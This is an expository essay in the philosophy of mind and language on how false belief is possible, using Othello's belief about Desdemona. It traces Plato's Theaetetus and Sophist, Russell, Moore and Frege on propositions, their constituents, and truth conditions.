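# How False Belief Is Possible: Propositions, Their Constituents and the Problem of Error

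## What a theory of false belief has to explain

The problem of false belief is the problem of how anyone can believe something that is not so. Greek philosophers were arguing about it by the fifth century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality in Ancient Greek Philosophy* (2003), and today it belongs to the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of language. A common example comes from the chapter *Truth and Falsehood* in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). In Shakespeare's play, Othello wrongly comes to believe that his wife Desdemona loves his lieutenant Cassio. He still believes something definite, since believing that Desdemona loves Cassio is different from believing that she loves Iago. But the love he believes in does not exist, so it is hard to say what his belief relates him to.

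Othello, Desdemona and Cassio are fictional characters, but philosophers who use the example reason as if the story were true. In the story, all three exist and people do love one another, and the only thing missing is Desdemona's love for Cassio.

### The basic terms

Othello's belief is about Desdemona, Cassio and loving. Philosophers call this property of being about something *intentionality*. Maps and sentences have it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* notes that the word has no special connection with intending to do something. The *content* of a belief is what the belief represents as being so, here that Desdemona loves Cassio. Bourget and Mendelovici, in *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, define content in a way that leaves open what sort of thing it is. Contents might be ordinary objects such as Desdemona, abstract objects outside space and time, or features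 of the believer's mind. Much of the disagreement about false belief is about which of these is right.

A *proposition* is that which people believe or say, and which is true or false. Iago insinuates that Desdemona loves Cassio, Othello believes it and Desdemona would deny it, and it is natural to think that there is one thing, the proposition, towards which the three of them take different attitudes. Whether there really are such things is in dispute. The *constituents* of a belief or proposition are the things, properties and relations it concerns: Desdemona, loving and Cassio. (Russell also counted Othello, as a constituent of his own act of judging.)

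A *fact* is a thing's actually having a property, or several things' actually standing in a relation. In *Some Main Problems of Philosophy*, lectures given some forty years before their publication, Moore (1953) explains what it is for a fact to be missing. Suppose somebody believes that Moore and his audience are now hearing a brass band, when they are not. The audience exists, and there is such a thing as hearing a brass band, but there is no such thing as this audience's hearing one now. For Moore, the mistake is essentially that the believer takes the audience to be hearing the noise when it is not.

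The *truth conditions* of a belief are how the world must be for the belief to be true. Othello's belief is true if and only if Desdemona loves Cassio. His belief has this truth condition even though Desdemona does not love Cassio, and anyone can understand the condition without supposing that she does. Likewise, Moore's listeners know what it would be like to hear the band.

### Believing compared with seeing and touching

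Many relations between a person and a thing require the thing to exist. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, to take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both must exist. The same goes for touching, and for seeing in the everyday sense. Othello can't touch or see Desdemona's hand unless there is a hand. Thinking seems to be different. The encyclopedia quotes a 1911 passage on this by Franz Brentano, the philosopher who brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy. Brentano wrote that if one thing is larger than another, or causes it, both exist, but when somebody thinks of something, only the thinker has to exist. He wondered whether thinking was a relation at all, and suggested that it might better be called "quasi-relational".

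In *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, Russell (1918) argued that we can say people perceive facts, because perceiving involves no error, but not that they believe facts, because some of their beliefs are wrong.

That is too quick as a description of visual experience, because people also dream and hallucinate. In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell held that the immediate objects of sight and touch are sense-data, such as colours, shapes and hardness. Someone who sees a ghost does have the sensations, he wrote, although no physical object corresponds to them. On that account the direct awareness is still free of error, and the mistake lies in inferring a ghost. In Bourget and Mendelovici's dialogue, by contrast, the character who attacks the idea that minds relate directly to everyday objects argues that a hallucination of a full beer bottle has a content although there is no such bottle,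 which puts it on the same footing as a false belief. The contrast is therefore safer if it is drawn between the verbs "see" and "believe". If nothing is there, Othello only seemed to see something, whereas he really did believe that Desdemona loves Cassio.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty can take the form of four claims, each of them plausible. (The *terms* of a relation are the things it relates.)

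1. Believing is a relation between a thinker and what the thinker believes.
2. A relation holds only if all of its terms exist.
3. When a belief is false, what the thinker believes does not exist.
4. There are false beliefs.

Four claims about Othello's belief that Desdemona loves Cassio lead to a contradiction: the belief is false, what is believed falsely does not exist, believing something requires standing in a relation to it, and a person can stand in a relation only to what exists. The first two imply that what Othello believes does not exist, and the last two imply that it does. Giving up any one of the four claims removes the contradiction.

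This list is a reconstruction, and not all the philosophers who worried about the problem stated it this way. The closest models have three claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the ancient debate as a conflict between these: thought is a direct relation to what one thinks about, relations need existing terms, and we sometimes think about what does not exist or is not the case. Marchesi (2021), in *A Radical Relationist Solution to the Problem of Intentional Inexistence*, compares two similar triads by the contemporary philosophers Tim Crane and Uriah Kriegel. All of these concern thinking in general. For belief, it helps to split the Encyclopedia's third claim in two, since a philosopher can accept that people make mistakes and still hold that the things they mistakenly believe do exist.

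Moore supports the claim that believing is a relation by comparing a man who believes that lions exist with another who believes that bears exist. Both are believing, and it is difficult to see how their beliefs could differ except by being directed at different objects. Cases like kissing support the claim that relations need existing terms. So does an argument of Kriegel's, quoted by Marchesi, that nothing can be square if there is no thing to be square, and that relations should be no different. Moore was strongly drawn to the claim that what Othello believes does not exist. When he considered a man with a false belief, it seemed to him that what the man believed was just the fact that "certainly is *not*". He saw that this made the belief look impossible, and he admitted that he had no clear solution. The claim that there are false beliefs hardly needs an argument, but Russell gives a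 short one. People hold incompatible opinions, and when two opinions are incompatible, at least one of them is mistaken.

The main families of views differ over which claim to reject:

- Protagoras, as Plato reports him, denied that there are false beliefs: nobody can believe what is not.
- Holders of the *whole-proposition view* deny that what Othello believes does not exist. He believes a proposition, which is there whether it is true or false, and only the fact is missing.
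- Holders of the *constituents view*, among them Russell from about 1910, deny that believing relates Othello to some one thing that he believes. It relates him to Desdemona, loving and Cassio, all of which exist.
- Philosophers who take a belief to be a picture or sentence in the mind also deny that believing consists in a relation to what the thinker believes. Othello is in a state that represents Desdemona as loving Cassio, and the world does not match it.
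- The early Stoics, and Marchesi today, deny that relations need existing terms, so that a person can stand in a relation to what does not exist.

Marchesi quotes the philosopher Graham Priest in support of this last option. Priest objects that his opponents infer that all relations need existing terms from one example that does, such as hitting. He is right that the inference is bad, but its conclusion could still be true. Marchesi therefore also argues that several kinds of relation can take non-existent terms.

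Moore pointed out that we have to use the same words, "that lions exist", to pick out both a belief and the fact that would make it true, because neither has another name. So the phrase "what Othello believes" can seem to stand either for a fact, in which case there is no such thing because his belief is false, or for something that is there regardless of the facts. Holders of the whole-proposition view think that these are two different things with one name. Moore had once thought so too, but by the time of the lectures he had come to suspect that the last four words of "Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio" do not name anything.

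### Wrong combinations and missing things

Every constituent of Othello's belief exists, and he goes wrong only in how he combines them. The same is true of the man who believes that Moore's audience is hearing a band. In other false beliefs, both the combination and one of the supposed constituents are missing. For example, some nineteenth-century astronomers believed that a planet, which they called Vulcan, orbited the Sun inside the orbit of Mercury, but there is no such planet.

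The two kinds of error are easy to confuse because both look like thinking about what is not. Berman, writing about Plato's explanation of false belief, illustrates the general puzzle with Bob's belief about Julie. If that belief has to be a relation between Bob and Julie, and Julie does not exist, then Bob cannot have it. The argument doesn't apply to Othello's belief about Desdemona, because she exists. Russell accused the pragmatists William James and John Dewey of confusing the two kinds of error. As he read them, they treated every belief as belief in some thing, such as God or Homer, so that the belief is true if the thing exists and false if it does not. He objected that a great many judgments do not have this form. He also thought the account failed even where it seemed to fit best, because if Homer never existed, then believing in Homer cannot be a relation to him.

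The difference matters for the four claims because an account of false belief could succeed completely for wrong combinations and still not explain how anyone can think about what is not there. A philosopher who says that Othello is related to Desdemona, loving and Cassio can explain Othello's error, but still has to explain that of the astronomers, who had no Vulcan to be related to. Missing things are a difficulty for true beliefs as well, since astronomers today correctly believe that Vulcan does not exist. Brentano had noticed that when somebody correctly denies that a thing exists, the denial rules out the existence of that thing.

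### Russell's three requirements

Russell separated two questions before offering a theory. The first is how to tell whether a given belief is false. He thought this very difficult and doubted that it had any completely satisfactory answer, since people often hold mistaken beliefs as firmly as true ones. The second is what it is for a belief to be false. Othello's belief raises the second question here. Even a perfect method for detecting false beliefs would not explain how a belief can be false.

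For the question of what truth and falsehood are, *Truth and Falsehood* lays down three requirements.

A theory of truth must allow for falsehood. Russell complained that a good many philosophers had built theories on which all our thinking ought to have been true, and had then struggled to find a place for error. Direct awareness of things is a bad model for belief because a person is either aware of a thing or not, and cannot be aware of it falsely.

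A theory must also make truth and falsehood properties of beliefs and, Russell adds, of statements. He says that a world of mere matter would contain facts but no truths or falsehoods, because nobody would be there to believe or state anything. This is the most contentious of the three requirements. A defender of the whole-proposition view can reply that the proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio would exist, and would be false, even if no one had ever thought of it. Russell called such a thing an *objective falsehood*. He admitted that logic could not refute the theory that there are such things, and said only that it was better to avoid it. The requirement therefore partly reflects his side of the dispute and should not be treated as neutral.

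Finally, whether a belief is true must depend on something outside the belief. The belief that Charles I died on the scaffold is true because of what happened in 1649, and the belief that he died in his bed is false for the same reason, however vivid it is and however carefully it was formed. Similarly, the evidence that Iago arranges makes Othello surer of his belief without making it any truer.

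Russell used this last requirement against the coherence theory, on which a belief is true if it fits into a complete system of beliefs and false if it does not. First, he argued, there may be more than one coherent system, since a novelist with enough imagination could invent a past that fits everything we know but did not happen. Second, two beliefs are incoherent only if they cannot both be true, which presupposes the laws of logic, so coherence cannot establish those laws. If someone supposed the law of contradiction to be false, "this tree is a beech" and "this tree is not a beech" would no longer conflict. Russell allowed that coherence is often an important test of truth, but he thought the coherence theorists had mistaken a way of detecting error for an account of what error is.

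Moore concluded that truth must be some kind of correspondence between a belief and a fact. This is natural to say of true beliefs, but it leaves a gap for false ones. He proposed that a belief is true if the fact to which it refers exists, and false if there is no such fact. He thought this definition correct but obscure in one place, because it does not explain what it is for a belief to *refer* to a fact. The definition needs that explanation because countless facts are missing, and a different one is missing for each false belief. Othello's belief is false because there is no such fact as Desdemona's loving Cassio, and the astronomers' belief is false because there is no such fact as Vulcan's orbiting the Sun. Something has to connect each belief with its own missing fact and not with the other's, and it cannot be a relation to the fact, since the fact does not exist.

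## Plato's puzzles about false belief and his answer

Moore could not say what connects a false belief with the particular fact that is missing. The problem of explaining false belief goes back at least to Plato's *Theaetetus* (Fowler's translation, 1921), which probably dates from about 369 BC. In it, Socrates and a young mathematician called Theaetetus try five explanations and abandon every one. In the *Sophist*, set the next day, a visitor from Elea gives an explanation that nobody in the dialogue overturns. This explanation avoids Moore's difficulty because it doesn't connect a false belief with a missing fact.

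False belief comes up in the *Theaetetus* because Theaetetus proposes that knowledge is true belief. (Fowler translates the Greek *doxa* as "opinion"; others use "belief" or "judgement".) On this proposal, some beliefs must be false, and Socrates admits that he has often puzzled over what a false belief is and how people come to have one.

### Mistaking one thing for another

Socrates assumes that to believe falsely is to take one thing for another, as when somebody takes Socrates for Theaetetus. He sets aside learning and forgetting, and says that a person either knows a thing or doesn't. If the person knows both men, he cannot take one for the other, because he would then be ignorant of what he knows. If he knows neither, he cannot think that one is the other. And Theaetetus finds it absurd that anyone should take a man he knows for a man he doesn't know. These are the only cases, so there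 are no false beliefs.

The conclusion is wrong. Someone who knows Socrates can see a stranger in the distance and think it is Socrates, as Theaetetus later points out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* reconstructs the argument as assuming that one has to be acquainted with a thing to think about it, and that anyone acquainted with two things will not confuse them. On this assumption knowledge of a thing is all or nothing, so the knowledge needed to make a mistake about it also prevents the mistake.

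The argument also treats a false belief as mistaking one thing for another. Othello's belief doesn't seem to fit this description, since he doesn't take Desdemona for somebody else. Scholars disagree about whether Socrates means to discuss only mistakes of identity or all false beliefs. The Encyclopedia article takes him to mean all false beliefs.

### Believing what is not

Socrates then considers whether a false belief is a belief in what is not, and argues against this by comparing belief with the senses. Whoever sees something sees some one thing that is, and the same goes for hearing and touching. So whoever believes something must believe some one thing that is. Someone who believed what is not would be believing nothing, and so would not be believing at all.

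The argument goes wrong by treating believing as a kind of touching and by taking "what is not" to mean "nothing". The Encyclopedia quotes a solution from the Plato scholar David Bostock, who separates propositions from facts, as holders of the whole-proposition view do, but Plato's own solution was different.

The wording of the puzzle already points to Plato's answer. Socrates asks whether anyone can believe what is not, either about something that is or independently of anything. He concludes that neither is possible, but his argument rules out only the second. If Othello believes something about Desdemona that is not so, his belief is still about something that is, namely Desdemona. Neither speaker in the *Theaetetus* notices this, but Plato bases his answer in the *Sophist* on it.

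### Swapping one thing for another in thought

Even if a belief must be about something that exists, it might be about the wrong thing. Socrates suggests that in a false belief a person exchanges one existing thing for another in his mind, and so misses what he was aiming at. Theaetetus is delighted with this suggestion and says that a man who puts "ugly" in place of "beautiful" really does believe falsely.

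Plato has Socrates reply that thinking is a silent conversation in which the soul asks itself questions and answers them, and that a belief is the verdict it reaches. So a man who believed that one thing was another would have to tell himself so. But nobody, sane or insane, seriously tells himself that an ox must be a horse or that two must be one, and nobody tells himself, even in sleep, that the odd is even. Someone with both things in mind therefore cannot mistake one for the other, and neither can someone with only one of them in mind, because the other does not enter his thoughts.

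This assumes that the thinker describes his mistake to himself as an onlooker would. Suppose a man admires an ugly statue. He has put beautiful in place of ugly, but he tells himself "this statue is beautiful", and there is nothing mad about that. The thought is absurd only if the statue is left out, so that it becomes "the ugly is beautiful". The Encyclopedia article attributes the problem to a closely related idea, that people are always fully conscious of the objects of their thoughts and so cannot exchange them by accident.

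### The wax tablet

Socrates now takes back part of what he granted at the start. He asks Theaetetus to imagine a block of wax in each person's soul, a gift from the goddess Memory. People press their perceptions and thoughts into the wax as they would a seal ring, and they know a thing for as long as its imprint lasts.

On this picture, someone can have an imprint of a man and also see him, but fail to match the two. Socrates knows both Theodorus and his pupil Theaetetus and has an imprint of each. When he sees them indistinctly at a distance, he may fit each sight to the wrong imprint, like someone putting shoes on the wrong feet. He may also fit the imprint of an absent man to the man in front of him. Differences in the wax also explain why some people make more mistakes than others. Hard wax takes shallow imprints, soft wax lets them run together, and in a small soul they crowd on top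 of one another.

Socrates also lists the confusions that remain impossible. For instance, nobody can confuse two things that he knows but is not perceiving, so every error must involve perception.

Mistakes in arithmetic refute the wax tablet model. Socrates asks about the numbers seven and five themselves, not seven men and five men whom somebody can see. Theaetetus agrees that many people who add them think the sum is eleven, and says that mistakes are even likelier with larger numbers. Since the sum is twelve, Plato describes the person who answers "eleven" as taking twelve for eleven. That person has imprints of both numbers and is perceiving neither, and the model rules out confusing two things under those conditions. Socrates concludes that either there is no false belief or a person can fail to know what he knows.

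The wax tablet explains how we can mistake one man for another at a distance, because a man can be present to the mind both as a perception and as an imprint. A number we only think about has just an imprint, with no perception to mismatch it with, so the tablet doesn't explain mistakes in arithmetic. These mistakes are still a test for theories of belief, including modern ones that explain propositions in terms of possible worlds.

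### The aviary

To explain the arithmetical mistake, Socrates looks for a sense in which a person both has and lacks a piece of knowledge. A man who has bought a cloak but isn't wearing it possesses the cloak without having it on him. A man who keeps wild birds in an aviary possesses them all, but has in his hand only the one he has just caught. Socrates compares the soul to such an aviary. It is empty in childhood, and whoever learns something shuts another bird in it. To use what he has learned, he must catch the bird again. An arithmetician knows all the numbers in the sense that he possesses knowledge of them, but he still has to catch the right piece of knowledge when he counts.

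He can then make a mistake without losing anything he knows. When adding seven and five, for example, he may reach for his knowledge of twelve but get hold of his knowledge of eleven, as a man might grab a ringdove instead of a pigeon.

Socrates finds this worse than the difficulty it removes. The man has caught a real piece of knowledge, and it is what makes him go wrong. If knowledge can make people ignorant, Socrates says, then ignorance might as well make them know and blindness make them see. Theaetetus suggests that some of the birds are pieces of ignorance, and that whoever catches one of those has a false belief. But the man who catches one thinks he has caught knowledge, so he has mistaken a piece of ignorance for a piece of knowledge. Socrates asks whether the man knows both, neither or only one, and every answer leads back to his original argument. If we say that the man also has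 knowledge about his birds and has caught the wrong piece of that, he needs a second aviary to keep it in, and a mistake in the second aviary would require a third.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the regress without relying on the ignorance-birds, by asking which bird the man is trying to catch. If he is trying to catch twelve and catches eleven, he must have mistaken eleven for twelve, which is the error that needed explaining. If he is trying to catch eleven, it is presumably because he already believes that seven and five make eleven, so the false belief comes before the catch that was supposed to produce it. The right answer is that he is trying to catch whichever number is the sum of seven and five. But Socrates cannot give this answer if each number has only one bird, because the sum of seven and five *is* twelve. He would need to say that a person can think of one number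 in two ways, an idea that the logician Gottlob Frege later made central to his theory of thought.

So the aviary adds more objects to the mind, all of the kind that caused the trouble. Socrates draws a different lesson, that he and Theaetetus were wrong to investigate false belief before finding out what knowledge is.

### Are the puzzles Plato's own?

According to the Encyclopedia article, false belief puzzled Theaetetus, who had earlier in the dialogue identified knowledge with perception, but it did not puzzle Plato. On this reading, Plato is asking what someone must assume about knowledge to find false belief puzzling. The answer is that such a person is a kind of empiricist, who thinks that beliefs come from sensations with no content of their own and that thinking is a series of simple images. The five failures show that beliefs cannot be built from such sensations and images. The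 article cites Plato's *Philebus* as evidence that he had no difficulty himself, since he treats at least some false beliefs there as unproblematic.

This disagreement is part of a larger one about whether Plato changed his views. Unitarians hold that he kept the same doctrines throughout his works, above all the theory of Forms, according to which justice or beauty is something real beyond just or beautiful things. They read the *Theaetetus* as showing how accounts of knowledge fail without the Forms. Revisionists hold that he changed his mind, and point out that the dialogue hardly mentions the Forms.

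The puzzles may have troubled Plato himself. Socrates says they have often troubled him, though that could be a dramatic pose. Scholars usually count the *Philebus* among Plato's late works, so it may show only that he had found his answer by then. And in the *Sophist* false belief is again a serious problem, for reasons that have little to do with perception. It seems safe to say that Plato came to reject the assumptions behind the puzzles, whether or not he once shared them.

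### The answer in the *Sophist*

In Plato's *Sophist* (Fowler's translation, 1921), a visitor from Elea wants to define the sophist as someone who produces false beliefs. The sophist will answer that there are none, because a false belief would be a belief in what is not. This objection has the authority of Parmenides, who had forbidden anyone to think that what is not is. Before contradicting Parmenides, whom he calls his father, the visitor asks Theaetetus not to think him a parricide.

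The visitor first changes what "is not" means. When people call a thing "not great", he says, they don't necessarily mean that it is small, since it might be middle-sized. "Not" marks a difference, which need not be an opposition. Plato likewise treats the not-beautiful as what is different from the beautiful, and it exists just as much as the beautiful does. Even being "is not" many things, in that it is different from them. Speaking of what is not therefore doesn't always mean speaking of nothing. The visitor has found another use of "is not" to which the old argument doesn't apply, but as van Eck (1999) points out in *Plato's analysis of falsity*, he has not refuted Parmenides on what is nothing at all.

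This does not yet show how false statements are possible. Van Eck reconstructs the sophist's remaining argument, which starts from the premise that every statement represents some state of affairs. If that state of affairs exists, the statement is true of it, even if the speaker had another one in mind. If it doesn't exist, the speaker has represented nothing and so has made no statement. Calling the missing state of affairs "different" does not help, because something that doesn't exist can't be different from anything.

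The visitor therefore looks at how a statement is put together. He distinguishes names, which stand for those who act, from verbs, which stand for what they do. A list of names, such as "lion, stag, horse", is not a statement, and neither is a list of verbs, such as "walks, runs, sleeps". The shortest statements combine one name with one verb, as in "a man learns". Someone who says this says something about a man rather than only naming him.

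Plato then compares two statements about Theaetetus, who is there in front of the speaker. "Theaetetus sits" is true, and "Theaetetus, with whom I am now talking, flies" is false. In Plato's account, someone who makes the true statement says something that holds of Theaetetus, while someone who makes the false one says something different from what holds of him. Flying exists, because birds do it, but it isn't among the things that hold of Theaetetus. Somebody who says that he flies is therefore saying what is not, but is still talking about something.

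Van Eck thinks the puzzle arose from treating a sentence as a long name. If "Theaetetus flies" were a name for Theaetetus's being in flight, it would name nothing, and would be as useless as a touch that touches nothing. He adds that the mistake is easy to make, since Russell admitted taking propositions for names of facts until his pupil Wittgenstein corrected him. Once the sentence is seen to have two parts, each part can stand for something even though the combination does not exist. Critics have objected that the puzzle was about Theaetetus's flight, which does not exist, and that Plato changes the subject by talking about flying in general. But if the sentence does not name his flight, it can be meaningful without it. This also answers Moore's question about which missing fact goes with which belief, because Theaetetus and flying both exist and settle what would have to be so for the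 sentence to be true.

The visitor extends this to belief by saying that thought is the soul's silent conversation with itself. In the *Theaetetus* the same idea had seemed to make false belief impossible, because nobody tells himself that one thing is another. It no longer does, because a man who wrongly believes that Theaetetus flies is telling himself something about Theaetetus, not that sitting is flying. Likewise, Othello picks out Desdemona and says of her that she loves Cassio, if "loves Cassio" may count as one verb.

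Berman, by contrast, reads Plato as still holding that every belief is a direct relation to something in the world. When Theaetetus is standing and Socrates believes that Theaetetus is sitting, Socrates has before his mind Theaetetus together with being other than sitting. He mistakes this for Theaetetus together with sitting, much as people mistake twelve for eleven. Berman thinks such a mistake is possible because the object is complex, so the thinker need not grasp all of it. A serious drawback of this account is that what a person believes depends on whether the belief is true, so nobody could say what Othello believes without first finding out whether Desdemona loves Cassio.

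### What "different" means

Readers who accept the outline still disagree about what flying has to be different *from*. University of Vermont course notes on a chapter by the Plato scholar Lesley Brown set out the options.

"Theaetetus flies" can't be false just because flying is different from *something* that is true of Theaetetus. If he is sitting and talking, then "Theaetetus sits" and "Theaetetus talks" would both be false by that standard, because sitting and talking are different from each other. The same would go for any true statement about a person of whom two things are true.

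On the Oxford interpretation, a statement is false if it says of Theaetetus something different from *everything* that is true of him. "Theaetetus sits" is therefore not false, since sitting is one of the things true of him, while "Theaetetus flies" is false because flying is different from sitting, talking, being human and everything else true of him. Crivelli explains Plato's account this way in *Sentences, false sentences, and false belief* (2012). The objection is that the Greek text has no word for "everything". Brown tried adding it to the visitor's summing-up and found the result "impossibly awkward", although she agrees that this interpretation gives a fine solution to the problem. However, the visitor does speak of "the things that are" in the plural, which can plausibly be read as all of them.

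On the incompatibility interpretation, a statement about Theaetetus is false if it says something of him that is incompatible with something true of him. Theaetetus is sitting, and sitting is incompatible with flying (presumably the visitor means flying as a bird does), so "Theaetetus flies" is false. "Theaetetus sits" is not false, because nothing true of him rules out his sitting. The problem with this interpretation is that the word *heteron* has meant "different" throughout the argument and would have to change its meaning just when the visitor reaches his conclusion.

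Brown suggests keeping the meaning "different" but limiting what the visitor is comparing. A ball that is not white has some other colour, and a thing that is not large has some other size. Likewise, flying counts as different from what Theaetetus is doing because it and sitting belong to one range of activities that exclude each other. In *Negative Forms in Plato's Sophist*, Meister adopts this reading and uses it to argue that Plato needs no special negative entities, such as a not-flying in which Theaetetus might share. It is enough that Theaetetus is doing something different from flying.

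The suggestion works for Theaetetus but fails in other cases. "Virtue is a square" is false, but virtue has no other shape. Gilbert Ryle had made a similar claim about denials at a meeting in 1929, and the philosopher Price objected that "the soul is not a fire shovel" is true although the soul is not some other implement. Othello's belief that Desdemona loves Cassio raises a milder doubt. On either of the readings that rely on incompatibility, the belief is false only if something true of Desdemona excludes her loving Cassio. Her indifference to him may exclude it, but it is not obvious that there must always be such a fact. The Oxford interpretation handles all these cases, because being square is different from everything that is true of virtue, and loving Cassio from everything that is true of Desdemona. It is the best of the four as a theory of falsehood, even if Brown is right that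 it fits Plato's Greek badly.

### Naming and saying in one thought

The visitor explains what makes a belief false, but says much less about how anyone comes to hold it. His account covers the belief that seven and five make eleven, which is false because making eleven is different from everything that is true of seven and five together. But he does not return to Socrates' question of how a man who knows both eleven and twelve can answer eleven.

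He also insists that a statement about nothing would not be a statement at all. "Theaetetus flies" is false but still a statement, because Theaetetus exists. Vulcan does not exist, so the astronomers' belief that it orbits the Sun may be no belief at all rather than a false one.

Plato's answer has a further gap, even for statements about things that exist. "Theaetetus flies" is a claim that can be false, while "Theaetetus, flying" is only a list of two things. Plato describes the difference by saying that some words fit together and that the speaker weaves a verb in with a name, but this leaves open what the weaving consists in. It can't consist in Theaetetus and flying being together in the world, because then the statement would be true. The speaker must put them together himself, without making Theaetetus fly. In speech, grammar at least shows that he has done so. Plato treats belief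 as silent speech, but he doesn't say what in the soul corresponds to a name or a verb. Someone can think of Theaetetus and of flying without yet believing anything, and Plato doesn't say what more he has to do to form a belief.

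## Belief as a relation to a whole proposition

On the whole-proposition view, belief is a relation between a person and a proposition, and it is the same relation whether the proposition is true or false. Othello, for example, believes the single proposition that Desdemona loves Cassio, and its parts belong together before he or anyone else considers it. Likewise, a thinker doesn't have to put Theaetetus and flying together to believe that Theaetetus flies, a step that Plato did not explain.

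In *Negation*, the German logician Gottlob Frege (1919) calls a proposition a "thought", meaning something that several people can think in common, not anyone's act of thinking it. A person may grasp a thought without taking it to be true, and Frege calls acknowledging its truth "judging". When Iago first drops his hints, Othello grasps the thought that Desdemona loves Cassio, and later he judges the same thought to be true. Frege insists that judging does not connect the parts of a thought, because they were already in order before anyone judged it.

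### Shared belief, inference and unthought truths

The most familiar argument for propositions is that people can believe the same thing. Asay, in *Russell on Truth*, finds it in articles from 1904, when Russell still held the whole-proposition view. Russell thought it obvious that every judgment, true or false, has an object, and that someone else can judge that object too. But "the same" does not always indicate a shared object. Two people can walk with the same limp without both being related to some third thing, the limp. So shared belief shows that beliefs can be alike in content, but it doesn't yet show that a common object makes them alike.

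Inference provides a better argument. Suppose that Othello believes everything Iago says, and that Iago says that Desdemona loves Cassio. Then Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio. This looks just like reasoning that if Othello trusts everyone Iago praises, and Iago praises Cassio, then Othello trusts Cassio. If the words "that Desdemona loves Cassio" name something, *d*, the reasoning has a simple form:

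- For every *x*, if Iago says *x*, then Othello believes *x*.
- Iago says *d*.
- Therefore Othello believes *d*.

The inference is just as good when Iago is lying, so *d* has to be there even if it is false. *Russell's second thoughts about propositions* (Speaks, 2007) mentions a shorter inference of the same kind, from "Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio" to "There is something Othello believes". Anyone who denies that there are propositions has to explain this "something".

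There also seem to be truths that nobody has thought of. On the day Charles I died, there was an exact number of pebbles on Brighton beach, and presumably nobody has ever had an opinion about what it was. If it is still true that there were that many, then something is true that is neither a belief nor a statement. After giving up propositions, Russell could reply that it is a fact that there were that many pebbles, but that there is no truth about their number until somebody has a belief about it.

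This reply is harder to extend to logic. For any two propositions, there should be a third that joins them with "and", but people have thought of only a few of these combinations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Multiple Relation Theory* raises both difficulties for theories on which propositions exist only because somebody thinks them.

### Frege on questions, "if" clauses and denials

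Frege's argument in *Negation* is aimed at someone who accepts true thoughts but holds that a false thought is no thought at all.

Frege starts from questions, such as whether (21/20)^100 is greater than the tenth root of 10^21. Most people have to calculate to find out that it is (the numbers are about 131.5 and 125.9). If there were only true thoughts, this question would have a sense only if the answer was yes, and people would have to answer a question before they could know whether it had a sense. But they have to understand a question before they can answer it, so what they understand cannot depend on the answer. Frege adds that trial by jury would be silly if the jurors could not all understand the same question, including when the right answer is no. When scientists discuss whether cattle can pass tuberculosis to people, and agree in the end that they cannot, there was still something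 they were discussing.

He then considers a sentence saying that if the accused was in Rome when the murder happened, he didn't do it. A juror can accept this without knowing where the accused was or whether he is guilty. Suppose he was not in Rome. The jurors still all understand the whole sentence in the same way, so they must also understand its first clause in the same way, although what it expresses is false. A beginner in geometry confuses a false thought with a sentence that has no sense when the teacher says "Suppose *a* were not equal to *b*" and he thinks this is nonsense because he can see that they are equal.

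Both Frege and the Russell of 1904 also use the rule that "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A". Suppose the accused was in Rome and is innocent. Then both clauses of "If the accused was in Rome, he did not commit the murder" are true. The rule turns this sentence into "If the accused committed the murder, he was not in Rome", in which both clauses are false. If false clauses expressed no thoughts, a step that every logician allows would replace two thoughts with none, which would be very strange.

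Finally, a false thought has to exist for anyone to deny it. "I cannot negate what is not there", Frege writes. He argues that denying a thought leaves it whole, whereas some philosophers had supposed that it takes the thought apart. If somebody cuts up a written sentence with scissors, the scraps can blow away in any order, but denying what the sentence says only inserts "not" and leaves the order alone. Besides, if one "not" broke up the thought that the Schneekoppe is higher than the Brocken (both are mountains), a second "not" would have to put the pieces back together, and nothing would prevent them from forming the thought that the Brocken is higher than the Schneekoppe.

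I think Frege succeeds in showing that people can consider a content whether or not it is true. It is less clear that the content has to be one object. Defenders of the constituents view would say that the jurors understand the same question because each of them thinks of the accused, of Rome and of being in a place. They may be right, but they would still have to explain how these things belong together in the "if" clause, where nobody is judging that the accused was in Rome.

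### Thoughts made of senses

Holders of the whole-proposition view disagree about what propositions contain. In *On Sense and Reference* (1892), Frege distinguishes an expression's *reference*, the object it stands for, from its *sense*, the way it presents that object. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus. Someone who does not know this might think that the Sun lights up the morning star but not the evening star. Since he accepts one thought and rejects the other, the two are different, although they concern the same planet and the same property. Frege concludes that thoughts consist of senses, so the Sun itself cannot be part of a thought.

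Frege compares this with looking at the Moon through a telescope. The Moon corresponds to the reference, the image inside the telescope to the sense, and the retinal image to the observer's private idea. The image in the telescope shows the Moon from one side only, but several people can look at it. A sense is likewise one-sided but does not belong to anyone's mind.

Socrates needed this idea to explain mistakes in arithmetic. "Twelve" and "the sum of seven and five" differ in sense, so someone who thinks that the sum is eleven is not thinking that twelve is eleven.

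Frege also explains how a clause can name a thought. Copernicus believed that the planets move in circles, which is false, and that the Sun seems to move because the Earth does, which is true. Both reports of his beliefs are true, so the truth of a belief report does not depend on whether the clause after "believed that" is true. According to Frege, the words in such a clause refer to their usual sense rather than their usual reference, and the whole clause refers to a thought. "Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio" therefore states a relation between Othello and a thought. This is also why one cannot always replace "the morning star" with "the evening star" in a report of someone's belief.

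### Propositions made of things

In *The Nature of Judgment* (1899), Moore argued that what we judge is not part of our minds. He was attacking F. H. Bradley's view that when we judge, we use part of a mental state's content, which the mind has "cut off" from the rest. Moore objected that I can't cut off part of an idea's content unless I already know something about that content. Knowing this requires having already made a judgment, which on Bradley's account requires another idea and another cut, and so on without end. Moore concluded that propositions consist of what he called *concepts*, which are not mental despite the name. They are the things we think about, they do not depend on anyone's thinking of them, and the world consists of them.

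According to Moore, when I say "This rose is red", I assert a connection between red and the concepts that make up the rose. Unlike Frege, Moore puts no sense between the thinker and the rose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Edward Moore* explains, for Moore at this time a true proposition just is a fact, so it does not have to match a separate one.

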